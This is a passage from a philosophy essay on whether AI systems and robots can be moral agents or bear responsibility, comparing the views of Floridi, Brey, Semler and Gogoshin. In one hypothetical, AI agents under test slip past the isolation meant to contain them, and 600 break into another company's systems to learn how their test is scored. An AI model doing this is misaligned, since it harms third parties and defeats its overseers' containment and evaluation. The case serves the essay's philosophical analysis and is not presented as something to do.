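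Her distinction also clarifies what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that the less people can control complex machines, the less we can reasonably hold people responsible for what the machines do. Semler thinks that some apparent gaps aren't gaps. If a bank puts a giraffe in charge of security and the giraffe walks off with the money, the giraffe has done nothing wrong, so there is no wrongdoing by the giraffe for anyone to answer for. The manager did wrong by giving it the job, and he is responsible for that. A real gap could open if the bank employed a machine that could do wrong but couldn't deserve blame.

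### Extending responsibility to machines

Gogoshin rejects the other step of the objection, the claim that robots can't be responsible. Gogoshin thinks praise and blame work largely by conditioning. Suppose a man breaks his promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment is unpleasant, so he is more likely to keep his promise next time, whether or not he understands why promises matter. People also seldom ask those who behave well why they did so. Gogoshin concludes that these practices require only that a responsible agent be able to follow moral norms reliably, and that a robot could have this ability.

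It might still be pointless to blame the robot. Gogoshin admits that a robot can't feel guilty and that we can't forgive it, so blaming it might create a "blame vacuum" and make it a scapegoat. But on this view something can be responsible even if it is never appropriate to blame it.

Gogoshin says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the ability to follow them reliably, even though we treat them as responsible. The theory therefore has the strange consequence that a man who has defrauded pensioners every week for twenty years is less responsible than an otherwise honest man who did it once. Gogoshin also acknowledges that we look into people's reasons when something has gone wrong. Whether someone is responsible matters most in those cases, so it is hard to see why the cases in which we don't ask about reasons should determine what responsibility is.

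Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, begin with blame rather than with responsibility. They consider only AI systems that have something like beliefs and goals and act on them, and they argue roughly as follows:

1. Blaming people has several valuable effects, such as changing how they behave.
2. If blaming something else would have enough of these effects, we have some reason to blame it.
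3. Blaming AI systems would have enough of them.
4. So we have some reason to blame AI systems.

They don't claim that this reason outweighs the reasons against blaming AI systems, and they treat whether such a system can *deserve* blame as a separate question. They also don't rely on retribution. They doubt that making guilty people suffer is good in itself, and they think blame probably couldn't hurt a present-day AI system anyway.

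Their conclusion is modest enough to be plausible. If telling a chatbot off improves its next answer, that is some reason to tell it off. But we can correct a machine without blaming it. Taking a bead out of MENACE's matchbox after a defeat, for example, changes how it will play. When engineers can retrain the care robot directly, blaming it as well may add little, and the manufacturer would probably be glad to have patients blame the robot.

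Altehenger, Menges and Schulte make the stronger claim that an AI system can be blameworthy, because its behaviour can show its "quality of will", roughly what it cares about and how much. If a machine must have desires to care about things, this defence of robot responsibility requires intentional states.

### A break-in by a group of AI agents

The positions are easier to compare in a case with many agents. Suppose a company is testing the hacking skills of 1,000 AI agents and has tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and 600 of them break into another company's systems, apparently to find out how the test is scored.

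On Floridi's account, these agents would be moral agents and accountable for the break-in if they also learned from what they found. He might also treat the whole group as one agent, since he allows that organisations can be agents. Brey would call the agents moral factors and look for responsibility among the people who designed the test and decided how to isolate them.

Semler's verdict would depend on whether the agents had mental states and moral concepts. In her January 2025 thesis, she argues that the AI systems of the time had no mental states and so couldn't act. If this were also true of the agents in the test, they, like the giraffe, would have done nothing wrong, and only any people who had been careless would have acted wrongly. The agents seem to have had the goal of finding out how the test was scoring them, but someone who shares Semler's doubts could regard this as merely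 a useful way of describing them.

It is clearer who would have to answer for the attack. The victims would demand an explanation from the company that ran the test and might sue it. The agents would probably be corrected rather than blamed, because engineers would contain them and change how they trained the next ones.

If 600 people out of 1,000 had broken into a company, a court would have to establish which 600, because punishing the other 400 would be unjust. With the AI agents, identifying the 600 would matter only because it might help engineers understand what went wrong. The engineers could reasonably change or switch off all 1,000. This fits Floridi's claim that we can deal with the source of an evil without blaming it. But it fits Brey's view equally well, because we can also contain and redesign a moral factor.

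### Whether the dispute is about words

We can find out how much of the dispute is verbal by dropping the term "moral agent" and seeing what the parties still disagree about. The table shows how three of them use the term.

| | Floridi | Brey | Semler |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | Not an agent | Moral factor | Not an agent |
| Care robot that learns | Moral agent, not responsible | Moral factor | Not an agent unless it has mental states |
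| Rescue dog | Moral agent, not responsible | Moral factor | Agent, but probably not a moral one |
| Nurse | Moral agent, can be responsible | Moral agent | Responsible moral agent |

Much of the disagreement about the care robot disappears without the term "moral agent". All three could accept that the robot caused the woman's illness, that it learned part of the procedure that led to the mistake, that engineers should correct it, and that nobody should blame it if it has no mental life. Floridi calls the robot a moral agent, but he doesn't claim that it is a full one in Moor's sense, with consciousness, intentionality and free will. Johnson and Axinn deny that the robot can *be* moral, but their view allows it to be the source of an evil. Floridi's conclusion would sound much less surprising if he called the robot a "morally important source of harm".

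There would still be disagreement about whether the robot did something *wrong* or only caused something bad. Suppose the designers, the nurses and the hospital had all been as careful as anyone could expect, and the robot still gave the woman the wrong drug. Brey would have to say that she was unlucky, as she would have been if a tree had fallen on her. If the robot had mental states and moral concepts, Semler would say that it had wronged her even if it couldn't deserve blame. Floridi says that the robot was the source of an evil, but he defines an evil by the damage done, so this leaves open whether the robot wronged her. Changing terms wouldn't answer this question, and the answer might matter to the woman, who could reasonably want someone to admit that she had been wronged.

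They would also still disagree about whether any machine could deserve blame. Gogoshin thinks reliable conduct would be enough to make a robot responsible, while Himma thinks the robot would have to be conscious. Both use "responsible" to mean roughly "a proper target of praise and blame", so they disagree about what responsibility requires.

The practical effects of calling robots moral agents are also disputed. Floridi expects that people would stop insisting on finding a guilty human after every accident and would find it easier to deal with harms that no individual caused. Fritz and colleagues want to keep the term for humans, partly to protect human responsibility. Either effect is possible. A hospital that tells the woman "the robot did it" may be accurately telling her where the harm came from, or it may be hoping she won't ask who decided to let the robot do the evening round without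 a nurse.
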